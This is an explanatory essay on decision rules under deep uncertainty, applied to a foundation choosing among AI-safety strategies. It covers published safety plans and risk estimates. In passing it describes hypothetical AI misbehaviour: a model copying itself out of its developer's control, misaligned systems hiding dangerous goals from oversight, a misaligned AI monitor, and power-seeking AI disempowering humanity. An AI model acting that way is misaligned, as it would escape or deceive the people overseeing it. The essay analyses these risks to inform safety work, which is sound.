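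The foundation's staff can follow the same steps by hand. Halt fails in futures 1 and 3 because careful developers stop while others carry on, so the staff could ask the campaigners to seek a halt that takes effect only once all the leading states have signed and inspectors can check compliance. Suppose this Conditional Halt has an effect of 0 in futures 1 and 3, because no halt begins, and +14 in future 2, because the extra negotiations use up time. The condition removes both losses but reduces the benefit in future 2, where Halt does best, by 6 basis points. If the campaigners refuse the condition, the staff still have to choose among the original three.

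### Three rules for the final choice

Maximin, minimax regret and robust satisficing are rules for choosing an option without using the staff's credences. Under maximin, a person chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Under minimax regret, she chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret in a given future is its shortfall from the best option in that future. Under robust satisficing, she sets a standard for an acceptable result and chooses the option that meets it in the largest number of plausible futures.

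| | Regret in future 1 | Regret in future 2 | Regret in future 3 | Largest regret | Worst result | Futures with +2 or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 | −4 | 1 |
| Research | 0 | 16 | 1 | 16 | +1 | 2 |
| Capacity | 3 | 14 | 0 | 14 | +2 | 3 |

In future 1, for example, the best strategy is Research at +6, so Halt's regret is 6 − (−4) = 10. Under maximin, the foundation chooses Capacity, because it adds at least 2 basis points whatever happens. Under minimax regret, it chooses Halt, whose largest regret is 10. If the standard is +2, only Capacity meets it in every future. Research had the highest expected value at the starting credences, so each of the three strategies is best under some respectable rule.

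Maximin appeals to people who want a guarantee, but they may give up a great deal for it. If Research added 400 basis points in future 2 instead of 4, maximin would still favour Capacity, whose worst result would still be one basis point better. Someone who minimises regret would take the 400 into account, because she counts a missed opportunity as a loss. Halt does well under her rule for the same reason. Not funding Halt forgoes at least 14 basis points if states turn out to be willing to cooperate, while funding it never forgoes more than 10 compared with the best alternative. Conditional Halt does better still, with a largest regret of 6.

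The economist Herbert Simon coined the term "satisficing" for a way of searching in which a person looks at options one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad explain that robust satisficing differs because the planner compares all the options together. She accepts results that are only adequate in each future so that she can get adequate results in more futures.

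### How the lists and the standard affect the verdict

Someone has to set the standard, and the foundation's choice changes with it.

| Standard | Halt meets it in | Research meets it in | Capacity meets it in | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 future | 3 futures | 3 futures | Research or Capacity |
| +2 | 1 future | 2 futures | 3 futures | Capacity |
| +4 | 1 future | 2 futures | 1 future | Research |
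| +5 | 1 future | 1 future | 1 future | Any |
| +10 | 1 future | 0 futures | 0 futures | Halt |

A funder content with a small, reliable gain would choose Capacity, while one who thinks only a large gain is worth having would choose Halt. If the staff set the standard after seeing the table, they can get almost any answer they like. They would do better to agree on the standard beforehand, perhaps by asking what effect would justify the money.

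The choice of strategy also depends on which futures are listed. If the staff delete the cooperative future as fanciful, the largest regrets become 10 for Halt, 1 for Research and 3 for Capacity, so someone minimising regret would switch from Halt to Research. The staff might instead add a future in which governments use their new expertise to join the race for powerful AI, with invented effects of +1 for Halt, +2 for Research and −3 for Capacity. Maximin would then favour Research, because Capacity no longer guarantees a gain. This future counts as much under maximin as any other on the list, even if the staff think it very unlikely.

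Even the way the staff divide the futures can determine which strategy does best. At a standard of +5, each strategy passes in one future. If the staff split the cooperative future into one with a formal treaty and one with an informal deal, and the effects are the same in both, Halt and Capacity pass in two futures and Research in one, though nothing about the world has changed. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making reduce this problem by generating futures systematically from ranges of inputs, but they still have to choose the ranges and how to sample from them.

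Another weakness of minimax regret is that its choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose Halt's loss in future 1 were −12 instead of −4. Its largest regret would be 18, so the foundation would choose Capacity, at 14, over Research, at 16. If the campaigners then withdrew Halt, the largest regrets would fall to 2 for Research and 3 for Capacity, and the foundation would switch to Research, even though it was never going to fund Halt.

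### Comparing the rules in climate policy

Modellers have compared rules of this kind in DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the world economy. They added the possibility that warming shuts down the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, and then varied four uncertain inputs: how much the planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide, how fast economies reduce their emissions per unit of output, how much damage a shutdown would do, and whether the currents are sensitive to warming. They used eleven values for each of the first three inputs and two for the last, which gave 2,662 futures, and treated these as equally likely.

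A planner who maximises expected well-being in this model cuts emissions by about 15 per cent in 2015 and 40 per cent in 2100. One who cares only about average well-being in the worst 1 per cent of futures cuts them by more than 20 per cent in 2015 and about 80 per cent in 2100, and eliminates emissions around 2135. A compromise between the two greatly improves the worst futures while keeping the overall average high. But near the cautious extreme, the planner gives up a lot of average well-being for a small further improvement in the worst futures.

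The modellers used the worst 1 per cent of futures because the single worst future depends on how many samples the computer draws. Some inputs have a small chance of being very large, so the worst case keeps getting worse as the sample grows. A planner using strict maximin could therefore choose a different policy just by running the program for longer. Anyone who applies maximin to AI has the same difficulty, because they can always imagine a worse future.

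The choice of rule also affects how much information is worth. Suppose scientists find out in 2075 whether the Atlantic currents are sensitive to warming. The maximiser and the extreme pessimist hardly change course, because the possible shutdown had little effect on the maximiser's plan and the pessimist was already cutting emissions heavily to guard against extreme warming. But for the planner with the compromise policy, the discovery is worth about 20 per cent of the world's output in 2005. A funder who puts some weight on bad outcomes may therefore have more reason than one who maximises expected value to pay for research into which future is coming.

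Robust planning has the advantage only in some situations. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared it with expected value and the precautionary principle in a simple model of a lake that suddenly turns foul if pollution passes an unknown threshold. Robust strategies did better when the uncertainty about a possible catastrophe was deep and the planner had enough options to find a robust one. The foundation has only three options, which is a good reason to look for ways to amend them before applying any rule.

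### Proposals for using the method on AI

Mengesha recommends Robust Decision Making as a framework for governing the most capable AI systems. He argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing failures and include little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. People who can't agree on the probability of a disaster can still tell each other what they would do if one began.

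He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as one in which an AI model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

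The registry is a proposal that Mengesha calls tentative. It would borrow the practice of testing plans against many scenarios, but it would not rank an international halt against alignment research. For that, analysts would need a model of how companies, governments and AI systems respond to one another. Supporters of the method have only sketched such a model, with inputs such as the speed of AI progress and the number of secret laboratories, and policies such as licensing and monitoring of computer chips. Climate modellers can check parts of their models against measured temperatures, but much of an AI model would consist of the same disputed judgements as the foundation's table. Running it 10,000 times would usefully show what follows from those judgements, but would not make them more accurate.

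### Is this expected value under another name?

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether deep uncertainty justifies robust satisficing. They doubt that experience can settle the question, because the method is new and its users often plan for results decades or centuries away. Nobody can yet see whether robust plans turn out better in the long run, so the method has to be judged mainly on whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

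A policy that is optimal under our best-guess credences may be poor, or even disastrous, under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. Some philosophers respond by using imprecise credences, which are ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. They picture the range as a committee whose members each have precise credences, and the decision-maker has to consider them all.

Each strategy has the highest expected value under one of the three sets of credences that the foundation's staff tried earlier. One existing rule permits any option that is best under at least one set, so it would permit all three. Another ranks options by their lowest expected value, which favours Capacity, at 3.0 basis points. Mogensen and Thorstad object that rules like these let one or two sets determine the choice, however many of the others favour a different option. A robust satisficer would set a standard,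 say 3 basis points, and count the sets under which each strategy meets it. Halt meets it under one set, Research under two and Capacity under all three.

But counting members seems to reintroduce probabilities. The staff have to give each member a weight before they can say that a strategy is acceptable to more of the committee, and those weights look like probabilities that the members are right. Leonard Savage pointed out that anyone with such weights can average the members' credences into a single set. With equal weights, the foundation's credences would be 30 per cent for future 1, about 27 per cent for future 2 and about 43 per cent for future 3. The staff could then maximise expected value, which they were trying to avoid.

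The method's history supports this suspicion. In the 1960s, Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of possible credences, and he explicitly treated all of them as equally probable. Lempert has named Starr's rule as an inspiration. In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues proposed a measure of robustness and acknowledged that using it is equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally probable and assigning a value of 1 to acceptable outcomes and 0 to the rest. Counting futures in the foundation's table works the same way. At a standard of +2, Capacity scores 1, Research two thirds and Halt one third, which are their expected values if each future has a credence of one third.

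Mogensen and Thorstad reply that weights count as probabilities only if exactly one of the things weighted is correct. Many philosophers who favour imprecise credences think that when evidence is vague, the right attitude is equally vague. On that view, no member of the committee has the correct credences, so a member's weight can't be the probability that she is right and is more like the number of votes she has.

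Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this reply will persuade. Writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct probabilities exist and people don't know them. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that the reply doesn't work for the usual form of Robust Decision Making, in which analysts count futures instead of sets of credences. Exactly one future will happen, so weights on futures behave like probabilities.

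The objection is strong, but it doesn't apply to every comparison. At a standard of +2, Halt passes in future 2, Research in futures 1 and 2, and Capacity in all three. Capacity passes wherever the others do and in at least one more future, so it comes first whatever positive weights the staff give the futures. They need weights only when each of two strategies passes in a future where the other fails. They still have to judge which futures are plausible enough to list. That is a judgement about likelihood, but a much rougher one than choosing between 20 and 40 per cent, and people who disagree about the numbers may be able to agree on it.

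### Why settle for an acceptable result?

Someone could care about robustness and still want the best option. Starr's rule, for example, counts the sets of credences on which an option comes first. Mogensen and Thorstad explain the appeal of aiming for an acceptable result by comparing Starr's rule and robust satisficing to voting systems. Starr's rule resembles an election in which each voter names one favourite, while robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter can support every candidate she finds acceptable.

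Approval voting and voting for a single favourite can give different results when two options are similar. Suppose 60 per cent of a committee prefers a combination of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 per cent prefers a tax alone. If each member votes for one favourite, the combination wins. But if someone divides it into versions with a large and a small subsidy, its supporters may split 30 to 30, and the tax wins with 40. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would also approve the other, so the tax would gain nothing from the split. This matters in planning because the way options are divided is largely arbitrary. The foundation could list Research as one strategy or as a dozen laboratory projects.

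Approval voting has this advantage only if the standard stays fixed when the list of options changes. Users of Robust Decision Making usually define an acceptable result as one with small regret, so whether an option is acceptable again depends on what else is on the list. Lempert and his colleagues defend regret by saying that leaders want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think consistency matters much more. They add that a catastrophe is bad in itself, not just in comparison with what people could have achieved. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable whatever anyone did, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

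However, a fixed standard for how the world turns out would be little use to the foundation. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe starts at 96 per cent in future 1, 80 per cent in future 2 and 64 per cent in future 3, and the staff regard 75 per cent as acceptable. All three strategies meet the standard in futures 1 and 2 and miss it in future 3, because none of them changes the chance by more than a fifth of a percentage point. A large government might be able to raise the chance enough to meet such a standard. A small funder needs a standard for its own contribution, like the +2, and can keep it fixed as proposals are added or dropped.

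Satisficing can also seem to permit choosing an acceptable strategy when another is plainly better. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that meeting the standard can be a requirement without being the only consideration. With a standard of +1, the foundation could rule out Halt and then choose between Research and Capacity by expected value.

They think the strongest objection is that approval voting may be better than ordinary voting but worse than some other system that needs no standard of acceptability. On the foundation's committee, for example, two of the three members rank Capacity above Research, and two rank it above Halt, so Capacity wins every head-to-head vote without anyone having to say what is acceptable. A robust satisficer would have to explain what the standard adds.

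### Using several decision theories at once

The research organisation Rethink Priorities also looks for options that are robust across decision theories. It still calculates expected values, but it plans to compare its options under three theories that treat risk differently. The first rounds very small probabilities down to zero before calculating expected value. The second, weighted-linear utility theory, can give bad outcomes more weight than good ones. The third is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed.

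In Buchak's theory, a person values an option by starting with its worst result and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. A cautious person might square the probability. Research gives the foundation at least 1 basis point, with a 60 per cent chance of at least 3 more and an overall 40 per cent chance of another 2 on top of that. Its risk-weighted value is 1 + 0.6² × 3 + 0.4² × 2, or about 2.4. Capacity scores about 2.5 and Halt −2.4. The foundation would therefore choose Capacity over Research, and Halt would be worse than doing nothing, even though the credences have not changed.

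Rethink Priorities gives two reasons for using several theories. First, each theory has a drawback. Expected value implies fanaticism, and rounding down means ignoring a chance of one in 100 billion while a very slightly larger chance could dominate the decision. Second, the arguments between the theories rest on conflicting intuitions, so Rethink Priorities thinks nobody can be very confident in any theory. It estimates that a person might need to be more than 90 per cent sure of one theory, or of a group of theories that agree, before she could safely ignore the rest. Someone who gives expected value a 50 per cent chance of being right and rounding down a 25 per cent chance still leaves 25 per cent for other theories.

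A funder who wants a strategy that does acceptably in many futures can't choose existential-risk work on its high expected value alone. Rethink Priorities reports that small changes in the kind and degree of risk aversion can alter what a funder should do. Even for someone who simply maximises expected value, the value of reducing existential risk changes a great deal with modest changes to assumptions about future dangers and how valuable the future will be. Rethink Priorities also notes that weighted-linear utility tends to give long shots negative values. By contrast, campaigns to improve how companies treat chickens were never the worst option and rarely did harm under the theories it compared, at least when the comparison covered only the next few generations.

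Risk aversion doesn't always count against existential-risk work, though, because people can be averse to different risks. One person may want to avoid spending money that makes no difference. Research has about a one-in-2,800 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and if she squares that chance it becomes about one in 7.8 million, so the grant looks almost worthless. Another person may care only about how the world turns out. If she squares the 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, a small increase in it is worth about 1.6 times as much to her, relative to a guaranteed benefit, as it would be under expected value, so she has more reason to fund safety work than someone who maximises expected value. As long as the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, she will rank the three strategies by how much each raises the overall chance of avoiding it, which puts Research first again.

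The foundation therefore needs to decide what it wants to be cautious about before it applies a risk-averse theory. A charity's trustees might reasonably worry about wasting donors' money, but it's hard to see why people whose lives are at stake should care whether this particular grant made the difference. Rethink Priorities hopes that stating such disagreements formally will help its staff resolve some of them. It had not yet chosen a procedure for combining the theories' results, and any procedure would have to weight the theories, much as the robust satisficer had to weight the members of her committee.

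The foundation's rule of thumb is to divide its budget among strategies. If effects scale with spending, an equal split between Research and Capacity yields +4.5, +5 and +1.5 basis points in the three futures. The expected value is 3.4, slightly below the 3.6 for Research alone, but the worst result rises from +1 to +1.5. The risk-weighted value is 2.6, higher than for either strategy alone. Someone minimising the largest regret would instead give about 62 per cent to Halt and 38 per cent to Research, which reduces that regret to about 6.

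## Preferring plans that need few other things to go right

The foundation could fund a faultless campaign for an international halt and still achieve nothing, because governments might refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat. Their signing and complying are conditions, meaning things outside a strategy that must hold for it to succeed. People who distrust their estimates can list each strategy's conditions and prefer the one with the shortest list, or one with several routes to success that would fail for different reasons. This criterion concerns what a strategy needs from the rest of the world, whereas robust satisficing concerns how many futures the strategy does well enough in.

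*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (Michael Dickens, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of plan. A depth-first plan follows a single path. Its first step works only if condition A holds, its second needs B and its third needs C, so the plan fails if any of the three is false. In a breadth-first plan, people take several actions that depend on different conditions. One needs only A, another only B and a third only C, so the plan can still work if two of the three conditions are false.

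Dickens would also like breadth within each part of a plan, though he thinks the first set of branches matters most because it covers the most probability. He expects such plans to make the biggest gaps easier to find. He wants AI companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed, and governments to make companies plan for a list of possible futures, including different speeds of AI progress.

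### How the chances combine

If a plan needs several independent conditions to hold, its chance of success is the product of their probabilities. Eight conditions with a 90 per cent chance each will all hold only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸), so a planner can be fairly confident in every assumption and still have a plan that will probably fail.

However, a plan with fewer conditions is not always more likely to succeed. A plan that needs four independent conditions, each 80 per cent likely, has a 41 per cent chance of success, while one that needs three, each 60 per cent likely, has a 22 per cent chance. Dickens concedes in a footnote that the probability of all the conditions holding together is what matters, and that a shorter list usually but not always makes it higher.

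If people pursue both of these plans and their outcomes are independent, the chance that both fail is 46 per cent (0.59 × 0.78), so the chance that at least one works is 54 per cent. That is about 13 percentage points higher than with the stronger plan alone.

The same arithmetic shows what a contribution to a plan is worth. When a plan needs every condition, its chance of success is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

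Raising *p*₁ by a small amount *d* raises *P* by *d* × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, which is the improvement multiplied by the chance that everything else holds. When any one of several routes is enough, and route *i* works with probability *q*ᵢ,

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × … × (1 − *q*ₙ).

Raising *q*₁ by *d* now raises *P* by *d* × (1 − *q*₂) × … × (1 − *q*ₙ), which is the improvement multiplied by the chance that all the other routes fail.

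Suppose one of the foundation's grants would raise the chance that researchers solve alignment by 10 basis points. If safety also requires AI companies to adopt the solution (80 per cent likely) and rivals to avoid deploying anything unsafe (60 per cent), the grant adds 4.8 basis points to the chance of safety. If nobody works on adoption and its chance falls to 20 per cent, the grant adds only 1.2.

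Now suppose that either solving alignment or a lasting halt would be enough by itself, and that the halt has a 30 per cent chance. The grant adds 7 basis points, because it matters only if the halt fails. If support for a halt collapses and its chance falls to 5 per cent, the grant adds 9.5 basis points. So neglect of one approach makes work on the other less valuable if both must succeed, but more valuable if either would be enough.

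A funder who trusts these probabilities doesn't need a separate criterion, because calculating expected value already involves multiplying them. A funder who doesn't trust them can count conditions as a shortcut. This gives a firm answer only when one plan needs everything another needs and something more, since the plan with the extra condition can't be more likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are.

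### Checking eight conditions against Google's plan

Dickens's main example is Google's safety plan of April 2025, which he considers the best he knows of from any leading AI company. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, aim to prevent severe harm from AGI. Dickens lists eight conditions and claims that the whole plan fails if any one of them is not met. The last three appear together here because they all concern using AI to solve alignment.

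| Dickens's condition | The position of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps | They assume no large jumps when inputs such as computing power grow gradually, but set no limit on the pace in calendar time |
| 2. There is time to find countermeasures once stronger capabilities appear | They accept that there may be very little time, and favour measures that developers can add quickly to current systems |
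| 3. Someone can tell which level of capability is dangerous | They define thresholds at which misuse could occur |
| 4. Tests reveal dangerous capabilities where they exist | They use such tests to decide whether a model needs protection against misuse |
| 5. The AI that helps with alignment is aligned, or people can easily spot its misalignment, or they can supervise it anyway | They use AI to help supervise AI, and add monitoring and access controls in case a model is misaligned |
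| 6–8. Google gives alignment research enough computing power; an AI able to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat; an AI short of superintelligence can solve it | They treat automated safety research as a way to speed the work up, not as the main aim |

The first four conditions are largely fair. Shah and colleagues state the assumption about jumps openly. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, a critic doubted that the assumption was likely enough to support a case that an AI system is safe. A defender of the plan replied that the approach should cope with larger jumps than those between OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though the assumption could be wrong.

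Conditions 6 to 8 are necessary only if Google comes to depend on AI for its alignment research. If it never does, and the other five conditions have a 90 per cent chance each, the plan's chance of success is 59 per cent instead of 43. But Shah and colleagues expect that AI may have to take on more of the safety work if progress speeds up, because people would have too little time to react. Conditions 6 to 8 would then matter most in the futures where condition 2 is in doubt.

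The claim that any one failure ruins the plan is also too strong. Condition 5 contains three alternatives, as Dickens notes with approval. He also credits the plan with two lines of defence, since its designers try to train an aligned model, then try to limit the damage if they fail. If training succeeds 70 per cent of the time and monitoring contains half of the misaligned models, the two together succeed 85 per cent of the time.

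Dickens's list leaves out the need for every leading developer to take comparable care, which Shah and colleagues stress. They call governance at least as important as the technical work, because an attacker can switch to a less secure system if only some developers protect theirs, and a careless developer who races ahead can undo the others' restraint. This condition seems at least as doubtful as any of the eight on the list. Dickens says his list is incomplete. He also wrote most of the post soon after the plan came out and isn't sure what the companies' plans are now.

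### Four scenarios and the case for a halt

Dickens considers *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) the broadest published plan. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from smarter-than-human AI. They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, and ask what would make each one work and how people could move from one to another.

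In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them. In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than human experts at all mental tasks, and uses it to control AI development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in charge and little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, rival states hold AI back by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. The table gives Barnett and Scher's own risk ratings beside the main things each scenario needs.

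| Scenario | Main needs | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Worldwide political will, monitoring and enforcement | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | A lasting US lead, aligned AI built in a race, no war or seizure of power | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Governments stay in the background and defences keep up with attackers | High | High | Medium | Medium |
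| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals can see and disrupt dangerous projects in time | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for the National Project. The United States would have to stay ahead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits in hardware or software, avoid building misaligned systems, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power. Under Threat of Sabotage, security at AI projects must be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to look inside and interfere.

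Dickens reads the report as showing that a halt depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding, while acknowledging that Barnett and Scher don't put it that way. They don't count conditions or ways of succeeding. They rate how dangerous each scenario would be, not how likely anyone is to bring it about, and they list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt.

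A halt needs many things to go right. Governments would have to agree on it, and Barnett and Scher think they currently lack the will. The agreement would have to cover dangerous work in every country, inspectors would have to detect violations, and the halt might have to last for decades. Researchers would still have to learn how to build safe systems before it ended, but they would not have to do so in a race, which is the halt's great advantage over the National Project. So a halt replaces a hard technical condition with several political ones, and someone who thinks governments are hopeless at cooperating could reasonably reject that trade.

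The second half of Dickens's claim is better supported. Barnett and Scher explain that a halt could come directly from an agreement or grow out of any of the other scenarios, for example if rival states tire of threatening sabotage and accept mutual inspection. For now, they ask governments only to build the ability to halt. This ability would help against terrorism even if alignment proved easy, and building it doesn't commit anyone to using it. Governments are also bound to be more likely to build it than to halt, since a halt requires both the ability and the will to use it. Some of the research they propose, such as tracking how much computing power leading AI systems require, is useful in any scenario.

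### Measures that help even if others are neglected

Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the adjustment for unreliable estimates, prefers to think in terms of a "playbook" of separate measures instead of a plan. Someone starting a company needs a plan, because the company won't exist if they do nothing. Karnofsky thinks AI risk is different because humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working to prevent one grows no further, although he considers that chance nowhere near good enough. His favourite measures do some good even with limited success, do much more with greater success, and remain useful when people badly neglect the other measures.

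Karnofsky lists four ways to reduce the risk. In alignment research, modest progress on giving AI systems accurate feedback in training might be enough for the first human-level systems, and a cheap method that also worked on far more capable ones could improve the situation dramatically. Even a vague, voluntary safety standard could lead companies to take more care, and governments might later turn it into law and enforce it abroad. A successful but careful AI company could pay for safety research and set an example for its competitors. Better security could make stealing an advanced model slow and unreliable, though Karnofsky doubts that security would be enough without the other three.

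These measures can still do harm. Karnofsky accepts that standards might slow careful companies and let others overtake them, and he considers helping an AI company the riskiest item on the list. His wife co-founded Anthropic and holds shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, which he says may affect his views.

The arithmetic for necessary conditions and alternative routes explains why he and Dickens approach the problem so differently. If catastrophe is almost certain unless several difficult things all happen, a measure that achieves only one of them is worth little while the others are missing. If the world already has a fair chance of avoiding catastrophe, extra measures mostly add to that chance. Whether someone prefers a plan or a playbook therefore depends heavily on how dangerous she thinks the default course is.

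The foundation's staff would also rank their strategies differently depending on why they are counting the conditions each one needs. Halt is the worst by Karnofsky's standard because it adds to safety in only one of the three futures. Dickens would point out that Research adds only 1 basis point in the worst future, and that making the world safe through research alone would need many other things to go right. He is looking for a strategy that would be enough to make the world safe, while the foundation is looking for the best use of one grant. A small funder has more reason to ask what must go right for its own contribution to help.

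### What a count leaves out

The conditions a plan needs are rarely independent, and this can greatly change the chance that they all hold. If a plan needs eight independent conditions, each with a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 43 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if the conditions always hold or fail together, and falls to 20 per cent if no two ever fail together. Conditions may hold together because they share a cause. For example, a government that takes AI risk seriously might fund good tests, hire inspectors and restrain careless companies.

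Backups, by contrast, help less when they tend to succeed in the same cases as the main plan. The two plans with chances of 41 and 22 per cent gave a 54 per cent chance of at least one success when they were independent. If the weaker plan works only when the stronger one does, the backup adds nothing and the chance stays at 41 per cent. If they never work in the same circumstances, it rises to 63 per cent. Google's second line of defence has this weakness because, as Shah and colleagues warn, an AI monitor could be misaligned too.

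The length of a list of conditions also depends on who writes it. A campaigner can write "the world agrees to a halt" as a single condition with a 41 per cent chance. A critic can divide it into four conditions with an 80 per cent chance each: governments see the danger, accept the cost, detect cheating, and keep the agreement going. The overall probability is the same, but the campaigner's version looks better because it has fewer conditions. Comparing two plans by their number of conditions is fair only if the same person has described both in about the same detail.

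Some plans need enough progress across several conditions rather than any particular one. In one informal model, the world needs 100 points from three pillars: technical alignment, careful decisions about which systems to deploy, and coordination between the organisations that could deploy them. It could get about a third of the points from each pillar, or 90 from one with the rest from the others. Progress on one pillar can also raise another. If researchers learned to read an AI system's intentions reliably, its developer would find it much easier to decide whether to deploy it. In this model, good coordination is necessary if the technical solution is mediocre, but not if it is excellent.

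Counting a plan's conditions also leaves out what happens when the plan fails, and a planner should sometimes add a condition to prevent harm in that case. Conditional Halt has more conditions than the original campaign, but at the starting credences it is worth 2.8 basis points and the original is worth 1.6, because Conditional Halt does no harm when the extra conditions fail.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

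In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75 per cent.

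In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this case to warn against splitting the path to an outcome into stages, giving each a probability and multiplying them into a very small number. He thinks the main mistake is to estimate every stage from what is known today. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, and the estimate for the fifth should reflect that. A second mistake is reluctance to assign very high probabilities. If ten stages each have a 99 per cent chance, all ten will succeed about 90 per cent of the time, but someone who cautiously gives each stage 90 per cent will get about 35 per cent. A third mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

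Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that all the earlier stages succeeded, so some people object to calling the method a fallacy, and good forecasters use it regularly. The dispute is over whether people can estimate those probabilities accurately.

For example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity would permanently lose power to AI systems that can plan and that understand how to gain power. Each credence below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

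| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
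| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Raising each of the first five credences by just 10 percentage points more than doubles the result, from about 5 to about 12 per cent. Carlsmith found that his low and high inputs gave anything from roughly 1 to 40 per cent, and that his own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

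To check whether the result depended on the number of premises, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He also restated it as a case for expecting to avoid catastrophe, which came to about 95 per cent. He admits that this is a weak check, since he already had the six original numbers in mind. He also treats the estimate as a lower bound and would add perhaps a percentage point or two, because an AI catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

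Carlsmith also points out that someone who uses very few premises, or simply guesses the final answer, may overlook how many things have to happen. The foundation's staff could use his check by describing each strategy once with many conditions and once with few. If the two descriptions led to very different estimates, the staff would know that their numbers depended on the wording.

People can make the opposite mistake with alternative routes. If they are a little too generous to every item on a long list, a weak collection can look strong. One reader of *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggested publishing many stories about well-behaved AI systems, in the hope that developers would train models on them. The reader thought this was unlikely to have much effect, but was cheap and compatible with everything else, so many such measures together might work. If ten independent measures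 each have a 10 per cent chance of being enough, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one works. If the true chance is 2 per cent each, that falls to 18 per cent.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) begin by asking how humanity could survive the next few thousand years, and they find four main ways. Science might never produce extremely powerful AI. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity. Or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so.

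Any one of these is enough, so the four work like layers of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if every slice has a hole in its path. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of survival from the probability that each layer holds if all the earlier ones have failed. If that probability is 50 per cent for each layer, humanity survives 94 per cent of the time. At 20 per cent, the figure is 59 per cent. To get the risk below 1 per cent with four equally good layers, the probability for each would need to be 68 per cent.

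The condition "after the earlier ones had failed" matters most for the last layer. Suppose people judge that AI systems have an even chance of having good aims and that oversight has an even chance of being reliable. If these were independent, there would be a 75 per cent chance that at least one works. But if powerful systems have ended up with dangerous goals, they may also hide those goals well. If oversight then works only 20 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 60 per cent.

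Carlsmith multiplies the chances that each step towards catastrophe happens, while Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each way of avoiding it fails. The two methods are mathematically close, and a person with consistent credences should get the same answer from either. But a reader can object to Carlsmith's argument by picking out the step that sounds most speculative, whereas with the survival stories she has to defend a position herself, by saying which of the four she is relying on and why.

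None of the four is easy to defend. Cappelen and colleagues think recent progress, and the money and talent behind it, count against a scientific barrier. A ban would require people to agree that AI threatens their existence, companies and states to give up large rewards, and all the competitors to stop together. AI systems might come into conflict with people over scarce resources, or because people try to control them. Oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful, but there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

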